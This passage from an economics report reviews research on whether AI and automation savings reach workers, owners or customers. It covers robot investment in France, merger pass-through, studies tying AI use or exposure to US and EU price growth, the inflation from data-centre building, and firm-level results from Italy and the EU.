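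Aghion and colleagues found that investment in industrial equipment increased employment. Part of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. Industrial equipment includes pasta machines, conveyors and chemical mixers as well as robots. *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2021), an earlier draft, called all this equipment automation but reported that robots accounted for only 0.04 percent of investment in the French car industry and even less elsewhere. Bonfiglioli and colleagues think the broader category includes many machines that help workers rather than replace them.

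Aghion and colleagues reply that machines of that kind would have raised employment in every industry, but they found a clear increase only in industries that compete with imports. They also found that employment rose after firms bought robots alone. But that result comes from a before-and-after comparison, which can mislead if the firms that buy robots are already growing. Aghion and colleagues saw no sign of earlier growth in their data, while Bonfiglioli and colleagues did, so the effect of robots on jobs remains disputed.

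Results can also differ between firms and industries because a firm that automates takes customers from its rivals. Aghion and colleagues found that competitors' employment fell when a firm invested. Yet the gains for the industry were at least as large as the gains for the firm, which suggests that some of those competitors were outside France. If all of them had been French, the industry's gains should have been much smaller.

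The researchers explain this with foreign competition. Buyers switch easily between a French product and a similar foreign one, but not between, say, plastic sheets and metal structures. To match its estimates of sales and prices, the team needed an elasticity of substitution of 6.25 between French and foreign versions of a product. With that elasticity, a 1 percent price cut raises revenue by about 5 percent. Earlier trade research put the average at 7.5, so 6.25 is plausible. Between industries the elasticity is close to 1, and at that level a price cut brings in almost no extra revenue.

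In industries with more import competition than average, a 10 percent increase in equipment was associated with 4.0 percent more employment and 5.1 percent more sales. In the other industries the increases were 1.7 and 1.9 percent, and neither was statistically significant. Some of the gain to French workers and owners therefore came at the expense of foreign firms and their staff. This may explain why research on the United States, where firms sell more to their home market, found that robots reduced employment.

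### When do workers share the gain?

Workers at the French firms gained mainly because there were more jobs. Hourly wages did not change after an investment, except for high-skilled staff, who earned about 2 percent more after four years. If a firm can hire all the people it needs at the going wage, it has no reason to pay more, even if its machines make them more productive.

Some firms share their profits with workers. *Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2019) linked US patent applications to tax records and compared firms whose applications the patent office initially allowed with firms whose applications it initially rejected. Firms that won a valuable patent became more productive, and their workers received about 30 cents of every extra dollar of surplus as higher earnings. The gains went mainly to men, workers in the better-paid half of the workforce and staff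 who had been there since the firm applied. Newly hired workers earned no more than before. The researchers think firms share the money with experienced staff because those workers are the most expensive to replace.

A patent also protects a firm from rivals for several years, so its profit lasts long enough to share. Firms that buy a machine or an AI subscription get no such protection, because their rivals can buy the same thing. AI is more likely to lead to rent sharing in firms that combine it with something their rivals lack, such as their own data or a strong brand. Even there, staff whose work AI makes easy to replace would have little bargaining power.

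### Costs that changed without new technology

Economists can use factory energy bills to measure how much of a cost change firms pass on to customers, because they can trace how energy prices affect a plant's costs. Ganapati, Shapiro and Walker (2020), in *Energy Cost Pass-Through in US Manufacturing*, found that about 70 percent of such changes reached customers in the short to medium run in the industries they studied. Customers therefore bore less of the burden, and owners more, than under perfect competition. Energy prices affect many plants at once, so a firm that saves money before its rivals do would probably pass on less than 70 percent.

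Customers may not gain when a merger cuts a firm's costs, because the merger can also weaken competition. In 2019 the drug companies GSK and Pfizer combined their consumer medicines in a joint venture that they expected to save about £500 million a year. *Merger efficiency and coordinated effects* (Bokhari, Ennis and colleagues, 2025) compares the prices of cough and cold medicines in the Philippines with those of blood-pressure drugs, which the deal did not affect, using quarterly data from late 2009 to 2020.

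Outsiders can't see a drug company's marginal costs, so the researchers estimated how buyers respond to prices and then calculated the marginal cost at which each firm's price would have made sense. They updated their results in *Coordinated effects analysis and the assessment of efficiencies* (Bokhari, Ennis and colleagues, 2026), a submission to the UK competition regulator. The *Southern Economic Journal* published the study in August 2026, according to the University of East Anglia.

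| Company | Share of 2018 sales | Change in marginal cost, 2026 | Change in price, 2026 | Change in price, 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | 8.3% | −9.4% | −6.6% | −4.5% |
| GSK | 6.0% | No fall found | +3.3% | +7.5% |
| Sanofi | 7.2% | – | +8.6% | +10% |
| Unilab | 67.9% | – | No rise found | +2.4% |

Pfizer may have passed on to customers more than it saved. In the 2025 draft, firms' average margin over marginal cost was about 45 percent of the price. If Pfizer's margin was similar, its 9.4 percent cost cut saved it about 5 on a product priced at 100, but it cut the price by 6.6. In theory, a monopolist facing constant-elasticity demand also cuts its price by more than its cost falls.

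Customers as a whole did worse, because at 2018 sales the price rises at GSK and Sanofi cost them about one and a half times what Pfizer's price cuts saved them. Sanofi was not part of the deal, yet it raised its prices by more than ordinary competition could explain. The researchers estimated how far the merged company and Sanofi took each other's profits into account. On a scale from 0 for ordinary competitors to 1 for firms that set prices as if they had a single owner, their main estimate was 0.945. Firms can come to set prices this way without any agreement, simply because fewer competitors remain.

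The study covers one product group in one country and uses list prices, which leave out discounts. In the 2025 draft, the researchers warned that the evidence of coordination with Sanofi did not hold up under some changes to the model. The size of the price changes differed considerably between the two versions, but in both, Pfizer's prices fell and GSK's and Sanofi's rose.

Broader studies also suggest that customers can't count on lower prices after a merger. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman found in *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement* that mergers between US makers of packaged consumer goods changed prices by between −0.6 and 1.6 percent on average. The effects varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5.3 to 6.7 percentage points. The study covered 50 mergers and 126 product markets, according to NBER's *Mergers in Consumer Packaged Goods and Consumer Prices*. Economist Ashley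 Swanson explains in Columbia Business School's *Do hospital mergers bring down costs* that US hospital mergers reduced costs only slightly while prices rose.

One reason may be the kind of deals companies propose. A merger that adds a lot of market power can be profitable even if it saves little, whereas a merger that adds none has to save money to be profitable. Metcalfe, Sollaci and Syverson (2026) therefore argue in *Proposed Mergers Where Efficiencies Are Needed Most Might Be the Least Likely* that the proposed mergers most likely to raise prices may offer the smallest savings to offset the rise.

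In *Should We Expect Merger Synergies to be Passed Through to Consumers?*, Leccese, Sweeting and Tao (2025) modelled a merged firm whose rivals can't see how much it has saved. If the rivals would respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices, the firm may prefer to hold its price and keep the saving. A firm that saves money with AI is in a similar position, because its competitors can see its prices but usually not its costs.

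### How AI differs from these cases

Unlike a merger, using AI doesn't in itself remove a competitor, so the merger studies are probably too pessimistic a guide to what AI will do to prices. They are more relevant if AI favours large firms and drives smaller ones out of the market.

AI has also spread much faster than robots did. Only 1.5 percent of the French manufacturers in the robot study imported a robot over two decades, whereas most US firms already report using AI. Savings from AI should therefore spread across whole industries sooner, which favours customers. However, reported use doesn't show how much a firm has saved.

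The result that depends on foreign competition applies least well to professional services. A French maker of plastic sheets can win customers from foreign factories, but an accounting or law firm mostly competes with others in its own country. If AI helps all these firms do the same work in fewer hours, their clients may not buy enough extra work to keep everyone busy. For these firms, the French industries with little import competition are probably the better guide. For software and IT services, which customers can buy from abroad, the industries with more import competition are more relevant.

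Robots mainly reduce marginal cost, while AI also reduces fixed costs, and fixed-cost savings reach customers more slowly, if at all. A firm pays most of the cost of a robot upfront, but AI suppliers usually charge by subscription or by use, so they can keep taking part of the savings for as long as the firm depends on them.

Whether AI suppliers keep more than the 2.2 percent in Nordhaus's estimate depends on how quickly rivals can offer something as good. Part of the boom in internet stocks in the late 1990s may have happened because investors overestimated how much value internet companies could keep from their innovations, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*. An AI supplier could also grow very large and still collect only a small part of the value it creates.

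Price changes will also be harder to measure. Statisticians can compare the price of a steel beam from one year to the next, but legal advice and software change along with the tools people use to produce them, so a price index can easily miss improvements in quality.

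## Have prices risen more slowly in industries that use AI?

In 2022 and 2023, US prices rose more slowly in the industries that used AI most, but AI was probably not the main reason. Highfill and Samuels, economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), found that prices rose by 2.3 percent a year in those industries and by 5.6 percent in the others. Part of that gap existed long before 2022. After allowing for it, they estimated that AI use was linked to price rises a little over 2 percentage points a year lower, and they stress that this does not show that AI caused the difference.

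Jakub Borowski, Jarko Fidrmuc and Krystian Jaworski found a similar pattern in producer prices, the prices firms charge for their output, across sectors in 24 EU countries. Producer-price inflation was 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points lower where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher, according to *AI and Inflation*, a summary of their article for investors (Swedroe, 2026).

Two other researchers sorted US industries by their exposure to AI rather than their use of it, and reached opposite conclusions. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation* (Abo-Zaid, 2026) found that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, producer prices rose faster in the most exposed industries than in the least exposed ones. José Carreño of Oregon State University found that prices in highly exposed industries have risen more slowly since about 2021. The American Enterprise Institute,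 a US think tank, publicised Carreño's result, and Asia Business Daily reported the institute's account in *AI May Boost Consumer Benefits Through Increased Entrepreneurship and Competition*.

| Study | Place and period | Measure of AI | Comparison | Price growth in the AI group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highfill and Samuels | US, 1997–2023 | Use, from a Census survey | 11 industries with 50 others | 2.3 points a year lower |
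| Borowski and colleagues, from Swedroe | 24 EU countries, AI use in 2024 | Use, from Eurostat | Sectors with more and fewer AI users | 0.3 to 0.6 points lower per 10 points of use |
| Abo-Zaid | US, 2007–2025 | Exposure of jobs | Top fifth of about 380 industries with bottom fifth | 0.7 to 1.1 points a year higher |
| Carreño, from Asia Business Daily | US, before the pandemic to early 2026 | Exposure of jobs | High with low exposure | Lower since about 2021 |

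### What the US gap consists of

Price growth in the AI-using industries rose by 1.1 points, from 1.2 percent a year in 1997–2021 to 2.3 percent in 2022–2023. In industries that use AI less, it rose by 3.4 points, from 2.2 to 5.6 percent. The estimate linked to AI is the difference between these two rises, so most of it comes from the larger rise in industries that use AI less.

The price identity introduced earlier shows which costs lay behind these changes. BEA treats whatever is left of sales after wages and purchases as payment for capital, so profit counts as part of the price of capital and there is no separate markup. The averages that Highfill and Samuels publish imply the following split, in percentage points a year:

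| | AI-using, 1997–2021 | AI-using, 2022–2023 | Others, 1997–2021 | Others, 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Capital, including profit | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Energy, materials and services | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Minus productivity growth | −0.8 | −2.0 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| Price growth | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 5.6 |

Productivity accounts for nearly all of the difference. Its growth rose by about 1.2 points a year in the AI-using industries and fell by about 0.9 points in the others. AI might explain some of the rise, but it can hardly explain the fall in industries that use little of it. Parts shortages may have contributed to that fall, because many factories were short of parts in 2022 and a factory without enough parts makes less with the same staff.

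Higher energy costs contributed nothing directly to the estimated gap in price growth, and higher material costs only 0.2 points. This is surprising because the AI-using industries looked well protected from a commodity shock. Before 2022 they spent about 1 percent of their sales on energy and 5 percent on materials, against 4 and 25 percent in other industries. Labour contributed 1.1 points, of which 0.7 came from workers without a degree. The AI-using industries employ few of these workers, while in the other industries the contribution of these workers' pay to price growth more than doubled. A shortage of shop and warehouse staff after the pandemic would produce that pattern even if AI had no effect.

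In the industries that use AI, labour's share of sales fell by 0.9 percentage points a year in 2022–2023, and capital's share rose by the same amount. Both changes differed significantly, in the statistical sense, from those in other industries, which suggests that owners did better than staff. But the comparison covers only two years, and the shares themselves, unlike their yearly changes, did not differ significantly between the two groups of industries.

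The size of the estimate is another reason to doubt that AI was the cause. It implies that AI lowered price growth each year by about as much as US executives surveyed by Barrero and colleagues expected it to raise productivity over three years. ChatGPT also didn't come out until near the end of 2022.

Highfill and Samuels also ranked industries by their use of AI in 2018 and got a gap of 2.4 points, slightly larger than before. They see this as a test of early adopters, but the result could also mean that the ranking picks out industries that differ in other ways. AI-using industries are also the most computerised. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), a study of US jobs, reports that across 19 sectors the share of firms using AI correlates at 0.92 with the use of cloud computing and 0.90 with the use of specialised software, where 1 would be a perfect match. Highfill and Samuels also rank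 AI use across 19 sectors, so they can't separate the effect of AI from that of being a digital business.

Finally, each of the 61 industries counts equally, regardless of its sales. The researchers defend this by arguing that they can still learn something about AI from a small industry. But with equal weighting, multiplying the 2.3 points by the economy's total sales would not give a valid estimate of customers' savings.

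### The pandemic can produce either answer

The same inflation can make AI appear to lower prices in one study and raise them in another. Suppose there are two kinds of industry, factories and offices. Offices use more AI, but AI has no effect on prices in either. After the pandemic, factory prices jump and then settle, while office prices rise later and by less.

| Price growth | Each year to 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
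|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | 2% | 8% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Offices | 2% | 3% | 4% | 3% | 3% |

The estimated effect of AI on price growth depends on which years a researcher compares. From the years to 2020 to 2022–2023, price growth rose by 4 points in factories and 1.5 points in offices, so a researcher comparing those periods would conclude that AI lowered it by 2.5 points. From 2021–2022 to 2023–2024, it fell by 7 points in factories and half a point in offices, which would lead the researcher to conclude that AI raised it by 6.5 points.

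The real studies are more careful than this, but their periods differ in the same way. Highfill and Samuels compare two years that include the peak of inflation with a long, mostly calm period, while Abo-Zaid measures what happened after the peak. His highest estimate, 1.1 points, uses the six quarters from spring 2021 to autumn 2022 as its baseline, when inflation was surging. His two other main estimates are smaller, at 0.72 and 0.77 points, and use everything since 2007 as the baseline, which dilutes the surge.

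He does try to remove the effect of the surge by adjusting for energy prices, suppliers' prices, changes in demand and a separate straight-line trend for each industry. These adjustments presumably explain why his estimates are nowhere near the 6.5 points in the example. But a straight line can't follow prices that shot up for two years and then stopped, so some of the effect may remain.

The European study uses Eurostat's figures on AI use for a single year, 2024, so it can't show whether a sector's price growth changed when its firms took up AI. Instead, it compares places and sectors with different levels of AI use. According to Swedroe, fewer than 5 percent of firms use AI in some service sectors in Eastern Europe, while more than 40 percent do in advanced manufacturing in the west and north. Across that range, the study's estimate implies producer-price inflation 1 to 2 percentage points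 lower where AI use is highest than where it is lowest. But Eastern Europe is also poorer and was more exposed to the energy shock of 2022, and either could make prices rise faster there.

Borowski and colleagues found no significant effect on prices at low rates of adoption. This fits the theory well, because competition should produce an effect only once many firms use AI, as in the earlier example with four rivals. The effect was strongest in services, even though manufacturers generally use AI more. AI may save more in office work, or services may differ from manufacturing in some other way.

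### Use and exposure measure different things

The difference between measuring AI use and measuring exposure to AI can't fully explain the disagreement, because Carreño and Abo-Zaid both used exposure and still reached different results. It may explain part of it, since both studies of actual use found lower inflation, and an industry can be highly exposed to AI without using it much.

Part of the answer is that exposure scores differ. Abo-Zaid starts from official US ratings of how important four activities are in each occupation: thinking creatively, getting information, processing information and analysing data. He averages the ratings for broad groups of occupations and weights them by each industry's staff in 2019. The ratings don't refer to AI. Lawyers and paralegals belong to the same broad group and get the same score, although AI may affect their work differently. In practice the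 score roughly measures how much of an industry's work is done at a desk.

When he used staffing figures from 2007 instead, his estimates roughly doubled, to between 1.4 and 2.2 points. He argues that some industries had already adjusted to earlier kinds of AI by 2019, which would have blurred the differences between industries. But a ranking made 15 years before ChatGPT may give larger estimates because it separates desk work from other work more cleanly, and desk-based industries may have had higher inflation after 2022 for other reasons, such as rising salaries. His result and Highfill and Samuels's both hold up, or get stronger, when the ranking predates modern AI. That makes the results more credible if old rankings predict who adopts AI, which they do quite well, but less credible if they mainly pick up lasting differences between industries.

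Abo-Zaid is reassured that three statistical methods gave him similar answers, but all three use the same prices and exposure scores. The method meant to guard against hidden causes multiplies each industry's score by an index of overall AI activity, so it still depends on the score. If desk-based industries had some other reason to raise prices after 2022, the increase would look like an effect of AI in all three.

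He suggests that the extra inflation comes from the cost of adopting AI, such as software, retraining and reorganisation. His lowest main estimate, 0.72 points a year, would leave prices about 2.2 percent higher after three years. Barrero and colleagues found average AI spending of $1,358 per employee for 2025, which is 1.4 percent of sales for a firm with sales of $100,000 per employee. If that firm saved nothing and passed on the whole bill, its prices would rise by only about 1.4 percent. The most exposed firms probably spend more than the average, so adoption costs might explain part of the effect, but spending would have to be unusually high to explain all of it.

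AI could also help firms raise prices. The Kansas City Fed's *Who Uses AI for Pricing?* (2026) reports that markups grew at firms that hired more people to set prices with AI, though this evidence covers only one use of AI.

### What newer data add

Carreño's comparison covers the longest period, running into early 2026. Prices in high- and low-exposure industries moved together before the pandemic and drew apart from about 2021. That was too early for generative AI to be the cause, and supply shortages explain part of the gap. But the gap did not close when the shortages ended, and it widened in 2025, when far more firms were using AI. If AI does slow price growth, its effect should start to show at roughly this time.

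Two other events would widen the gap even if AI saved no money. The United States raised tariffs in 2025, which add more to the cost of goods than to the cost of office services, and the energy shock of 2026 hit factories harder than offices. If exposed industries did have lower inflation after 2022, as Asia Business Daily reports, then Abo-Zaid's finding of a relative rise can be true only if it means that their advantage shrank from its peak.

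Carreño's explanation is that AI makes it cheaper to start a business, and competition from new firms holds prices down. In 2025, start-up activity in sectors highly exposed to AI grew about 9 percentage points more than pre-pandemic trends would have predicted. The increase included both incorporated companies that planned to hire staff and self-employed people. Savings in fixed costs can also reach customers through competition from new firms.

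Gallacher (2026), in *Firm Entry and AI Exposure*, found a similar link in applications to start US businesses. It appeared tentatively in early 2023, faded by early 2024, then returned and kept growing until March 2026. This timing fits the spread of useful AI tools better than the pandemic, although he can't rule out other trends in the same sectors. An application may also never lead to a firm that takes customers from its rivals, so a rise in applications is weak evidence about prices.

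Central banks have not yet seen AI lower inflation in the economy as a whole. In August 2026, the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* described such an effect as possible but not yet evident. Philip Lane of the European Central Bank said in *AI and the euro area economy* that AI's effects on productivity, jobs and inflation in the euro area remain limited and uncertain. Economists at the Federal Reserve Board judged in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) that most US firms still used AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent improvement in productivity probably came from causes that predate generative AI.

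Productivity gains can still lower prices. The St. Louis Fed's *Do Productivity Booms Push Down Prices?* (2026) reports that producer-price inflation has fallen in US industries with unusually strong productivity growth, relative to other industries. The evidence is therefore weaker on how much AI had raised productivity by 2025 than on whether a large rise would eventually lower prices.

### When the product changes along with the price

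All these studies depend on price indexes, which can be misleading if they don't account for changes in quality. If a software company adds an AI assistant and raises its price by 10 percent, the increase may reflect a better product. The US consumer price index for software isn't adjusted for quality, as O'Trakoun (2026) explains in *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation*, so the whole 10 percent counts as inflation. This overstates inflation in industries that use AI to improve their products, though not for customers who didn't want the assistant.

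Service prices are also hard to measure. Suppose a consultant charges 200 an hour and AI cuts a job from ten hours to five. The client's bill falls from 2,000 to 1,000, but an index that tracks hourly rates shows no change. If the consultant switches to a fixed fee of 1,500, the client still saves a quarter, but the consultant now earns 300 an hour, and a statistician who divides the fee by the hours would record a 50 percent price rise.

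The index can also understate price rises. A firm that replaces its helpline with a poor chatbot and charges the same has in effect raised its price, because customers get less for their money, but the index misses this. Industries that use AI sell a lot of services and software, so missed changes in quality could have a large effect on the measured gap in price growth between them and other industries, and it isn't obvious in which direction.

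The cost data also have gaps. BEA assumes that every industry pays the same price for a given input, so measured input costs can differ between industries only because they buy a different mix of inputs. BEA also has no separate figure for what each industry spends on AI. Its paper *AI's Relationship With Costs and Prices* calls for both that figure and a price index for AI that holds quality constant. With these, economists could compare an industry's AI spending directly with its other costs, instead of inferring the effect of AI from which industries say they use it.

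### What building AI has done to prices

Firms that use AI may save money, but the companies that build it have to buy chips, buildings and electricity, and their buying raises prices for others. Abo-Zaid puts both effects into one formula. If z measures how much AI the economy uses and p is the price level, both in logarithms, then

∂p/∂z = (γ − ψ + λχ) / (1 + λσ)

Here ψ is the rise in productivity, which lowers prices, and γ is the rise in markups. The effect of extra demand is λχ, where χ is how much AI adds to demand and λ is how fast marginal cost rises with output. The elasticity of demand, σ, dampens the total effect on prices, because customers buy less when prices rise.

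Suppose ψ is 3, γ is 1, λ is 0.5 and σ is 2. If AI adds little to demand, with χ at 2, the formula gives −0.5 and prices fall. If AI adds more, with χ at 6, it gives +0.5 and prices rise, even though AI has raised firms' productivity by the same amount. Demand from a building boom can therefore hide real savings.

Chips are where the boom shows most clearly. Makers can't add factories quickly, so when demand jumps the price rises and existing producers earn more on each unit. O'Trakoun, an economist at the Richmond Fed, collected the following US price rises over 12 months, each the highest since its series began:

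| Product | Price rise | Month in 2026 | Series began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors and electronic components | 26.0% | April | 1984 |
| Computers and related equipment | 7.8% | February | 1995 |
| Application software | 8.5% | May | 1998 |
| Engineering for power and utility projects | 7.3% | May | 2009 |
| Software and accessories bought by consumers | 14.5% | May | 1977 |

Prices of switchgear, which controls the flow of electricity in power systems, also rose by more than 10 percent. Consumer software makes up a little over 1 percent of household spending, yet it added more than 0.15 percentage points to annual US inflation in May. Some of that increase comes from the quality problem described above.

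The AI boom also makes shoppers pay more for products that have little to do with AI. In *人工智能技术红利未至，通胀冲击先行*, a commentary for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Yang and An (2026) report that data centres will take about 70 percent of the world's output of high-bandwidth memory chips in 2026. Chip makers have moved capacity to these profitable orders, so makers of cars, industrial equipment and consumer electronics are paying up to 50 percent more for ordinary memory. In August 2026, CBS News' *AI is driving up consumer prices* cited analysts who said AI investment was pushing up the cost of smartphones and other gadgets.

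US consumers paid 5.9 percent more for electricity in May 2026 than a year earlier, while prices overall rose by 4.2 percent. Yang and An attribute the difference to competition from data centres for limited grid capacity. Data centres use only about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, though their share is far higher in some regions. The conflict in the Middle East was also raising energy costs, and the figures don't separate its effect from that of data centres.

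The data-centre boom also distorts comparisons between industries. If carmakers pay more for memory because of data centres, prices rise faster in an industry that uses relatively little AI. Firms that use a lot of AI then appear to have held their prices down, even if AI saved them nothing. Software has the opposite effect, because its makers are among the heaviest users of AI and have been raising their prices quickly. Comparisons that include 2025 and 2026 therefore mix the effects of using AI with the effects of building it. To separate the two, a researcher would have to exclude chip, computer and software makers and adjust for what other industries pay them.

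Estimates of the total effect on inflation vary widely. Abo-Zaid measures the average relationship between quarterly US inflation and changes in several indexes of AI activity, then multiplies each quarter's change by that average. With his broadest index, he estimates that AI added about 0.2 percentage points a year to inflation. With an index based on AI patents, the estimate is zero. With one based on the stock of equipment, software, research and buildings, it is more than 1 point, over half of the Fed's 2 percent target. That last figure isn't credible as a measure of AI's effect, because the index includes ordinary office computers, commercial buildings and much else that isn't AI. Even the 0.2-point estimate reflects only a correlation, as he acknowledges.

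Yang and An cite a model-based estimate that higher computing bills added 0.18 to 0.41 percentage points to US core inflation, which excludes food and energy, between January 2022 and April 2026. Firms that use AI pay these bills, so they bear part of the cost of building AI, which reduces their savings from using it.

Opinions differ on how long this will last. Abo-Zaid projects that AI could leave inflation a percentage point or more higher over the next ten years. Irwin (2026) reports that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, expects the pressure on prices to continue in the near term and productivity gains to bring modest relief within the next few years (*Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*). Her view fits better with what earlier technologies did, since factories for chips and power equipment eventually catch up with demand, but that will take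 time. Yang and An report that a shortage of grid connections has pushed 30 to 50 percent of planned data-centre projects back to 2028, and they expect the pressure on hardware prices to last another two or three years.

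## What happens to prices, profits and pay inside firms that adopt AI?

Industry averages mix firms that use AI with firms that don't and can't show where any one firm's saving went. *The economic impact of artificial intelligence* (Ropele and Tagliabracci, 2026) followed prices, profits and pay in the same Italian firms. In the first two years of rapid AI adoption, adopters' profits rose, but their prices and labour cost per employee did not clearly change. However, they expected to raise prices by less over the following year.

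### Italian firms kept the early gains

In the third quarter of 2024, the Bank of Italy included questions about AI in its quarterly survey of firms with at least 50 employees. About 11 percent already used it, 28 percent planned to within two years, and 33 percent said it was not important to their business. The rest gave no clear answer. Ropele and Tagliabracci, economists at the bank, matched the answers with company accounts and social-security records. They then used difference-in-differences to compare the adopters with the firms that considered AI unimportant, treating 2016–2022 as the period before adoption and 2023–2024 as the period after. For prices, the later period starts in mid-2022.

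| Outcome | Estimated effect of AI | Rough range consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Value added per employee | +4.4% | +1% to +8% |
| Operating profit (EBITDA) per employee | +8.8% | −2% to +20% |
| Labour cost per employee | −1.3% | −3% to +1% |
| Number of employees (2023 only) | +0.4% | −1% to +2% |
| Price change over the past year | +0.2 points | −0.2 to +0.6 points |
| Expected price change over the next year | −0.4 points | −0.8 to +0.1 points |

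These effects come from the paper's results tables. In the text, Ropele and Tagliabracci give larger gains per employee of 5.2 percent for value added and 11.9 percent for EBITDA. In both sets of figures, the profit estimate is much less certain than the productivity estimate.

EBITDA, or profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, equals value added minus labour costs. A firm with value added of 80,000 and labour costs of 50,000 per employee has EBITDA of 30,000 per employee. If value added rises by 4.4 percent and labour costs stay the same, EBITDA rises by 3,520, or about 12 percent. The gains in value added and EBITDA are therefore largely the same money, and the percentage gain in EBITDA is larger because it starts from a smaller base. Value added is measured after a firm pays its outside suppliers, so the gain already allows for any AI subscriptions.

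Staff got no clear share of the gain. A rise of more than about 1 percent in labour cost per employee would not fit the data. Two years may be too short for a pay rise to show, though, because unions and employers set much of Italian pay in national agreements that usually last several years. Adopters' white-collar workforce grew by about 2 percent in 2023 and their blue-collar workforce shrank by about 7 percent. But the blue-collar share of their staff was already changing differently from that of other firms before 2023, so AI may not explain the shift.

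The price result fits the theory, because only one firm in nine had adopted AI and most of the adopters' rivals had saved nothing. The comparison would also miss a price cut that spread to the whole sector, as in the earlier example with four rivals. The smaller expected price rises are harder to interpret. Adopters had become less likely to expect labour and material costs to push up their prices, while their competitors' prices played no clear part. Adopters seem to expect their costs to rise more slowly, and competition may not yet be forcing them to share the gain.

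The survey did not record when firms adopted AI, so the study treats a firm that started in 2019 and one that started in mid-2024 as both adopting in 2023. The survey question gave cloud computing and robotics as examples of AI, which makes it far too broad to isolate the effect of chatbots. Early adopters also tend to be larger and to pay more, so they may have done better in 2023 and 2024 for reasons other than AI. Their profits had not clearly diverged from those of other firms before 2023, but EBITDA per employee only narrowly passed the test for this.

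Ropele and Tagliabracci also adjusted their estimates for each firm's sales and staff numbers, which largely removes any gain from selling more with the same staff. The remaining gain comes mostly from firms keeping more of each euro of sales, for example because they buy less from other firms.

This may help explain why a newer study from the same central bank found no systematic effect on turnover per employee, employment or investment. In *L'adozione dell'intelligenza artificiale*, Bellomarini, Bertolotti and colleagues (2026) used a different Bank of Italy survey, which covers firms with at least 20 employees and records the year each one adopted AI. They compared firms that adopted in 2024, 2025 or 2026 with similar firms that had not yet done so, about 900 firms in all. Both results could be right, because a firm that uses AI to produce translations it used to buy increases its value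 added while its turnover stays the same.

The newer study has better data on timing but covers less time in which to observe any effect. In the same survey, 70 percent of the firms that used AI said it had not affected their labour productivity so far, while half expected it to raise productivity over the next three years. By early 2026, 32 percent of firms had adopted AI, but only 5 percent used it intensively.

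### Heavy users in the euro area expect to charge more

The European Central Bank asked about 6,000 firms in 12 euro-area countries how much they used AI. In December 2025, about 70 percent used it at least a little, but only 7 percent called their use significant, according to *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area* by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues. These firms expected to raise their selling prices by 0.85 percentage points more over the next 12 months than non-users of similar size in the same country and sector. Firms that used AI less expected about the same price rises as non-users.

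Heavy users did not expect to raise wages faster than other firms, and they expected no difference in the cost of their other inputs. If these expectations came true, the extra money from customers would go to owners or AI suppliers. But the higher price may reflect a better product. For example, a software firm might add an AI assistant and charge more for it, and its customers could still be better off.

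Ferrando and colleagues compared firms at one point in time, so their result can't show that AI caused the difference. Heavy users were also 17 percentage points more likely than non-users to expect higher turnover, and firms that expect higher sales often expect to charge more, whatever technology they use. The Italian estimate is based on changes within firms over several years, and it covers an earlier period when few firms used AI heavily. The two findings on expected prices therefore don't contradict each other, but neither is strong evidence about the prices customers have paid.

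In the ECB survey, about 80 percent of firms underestimated how many of their domestic competitors had invested in AI, by 18 percentage points on average. Large firms' estimates were further off than small firms'. A firm that wrongly thinks its rivals have not cut their costs has less reason to fear being undercut, so it may hold its prices for longer.

### European workers may have gained too

Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) reach a more positive conclusion about pay in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*. They work at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, and the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's lending arm. Using EIB surveys of about 12,000 EU firms a year from 2019 to 2024, they estimated that AI raised turnover per employee by 4 percent, value added per employee by 3.4 percent and wages per employee by about 3.3 percent, with no clear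 effect on the number of staff. The productivity gains came mainly in medium-sized and large firms.

If the firm with value added of 80,000 per employee matched these results, it would gain 2,720 per employee, of which 1,650 would go to pay and 1,070 to profit. Workers would get about 60 percent of the gain, compared with none in the Italian study.

Successful firms are more likely to adopt AI, so the BIS and EIB team matched each EU firm with the five most similar American firms, based on sector, size, investment per employee, innovation, use of bonds or shares to raise money, and whether managers tracked performance against set targets. If most of the five used AI, the team counted the EU firm as an adopter, whether or not it used AI itself. The team assumed that American firms' decisions don't depend on European conditions.

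The weakness is that the match still depends on the European firm's own qualities. A firm that innovates and tracks its performance closely tends to be matched with American firms that use AI, and it may also be more productive and pay better for reasons unrelated to AI. The researchers adjusted for investment, profitability, debt and total assets, but some of this bias probably remains.

Their question also covered big data analytics as well as AI, and most of the period came before ChatGPT. Older systems often needed specialists to build and run them, so higher average pay could mean that the firms hired more specialists. Only records that follow individual workers could show whether existing staff got a rise.

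| Study | Firms and period | Productivity | Pay | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ropele and Tagliabracci | Italy, 2016–2024 | Value added per employee up 4.4% | No clear change in labour cost per employee | No clear change; smaller rises expected |
| Bellomarini and colleagues | Italy, 2022–2026 | No clear change in turnover per employee | – | – |
| Ferrando and colleagues | 12 euro-area countries, 2025 | No clear difference overall | No difference in expected wages | Heavy users expect larger rises |
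| Aldasoro and colleagues | EU, 2019–2024 | Turnover per employee up 4% | Up 3.3% per employee | – |

### What executives say they gained

Most executives have not yet seen a productivity gain from AI that their firms could divide. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69 percent of the firms used AI, but 89 percent of executives said it had not changed their firm's sales per employee over the past three years. The average reported effect was a rise of about 0.29 percent, an approximate figure because executives chose from broad bands and the researchers assigned each band a value.

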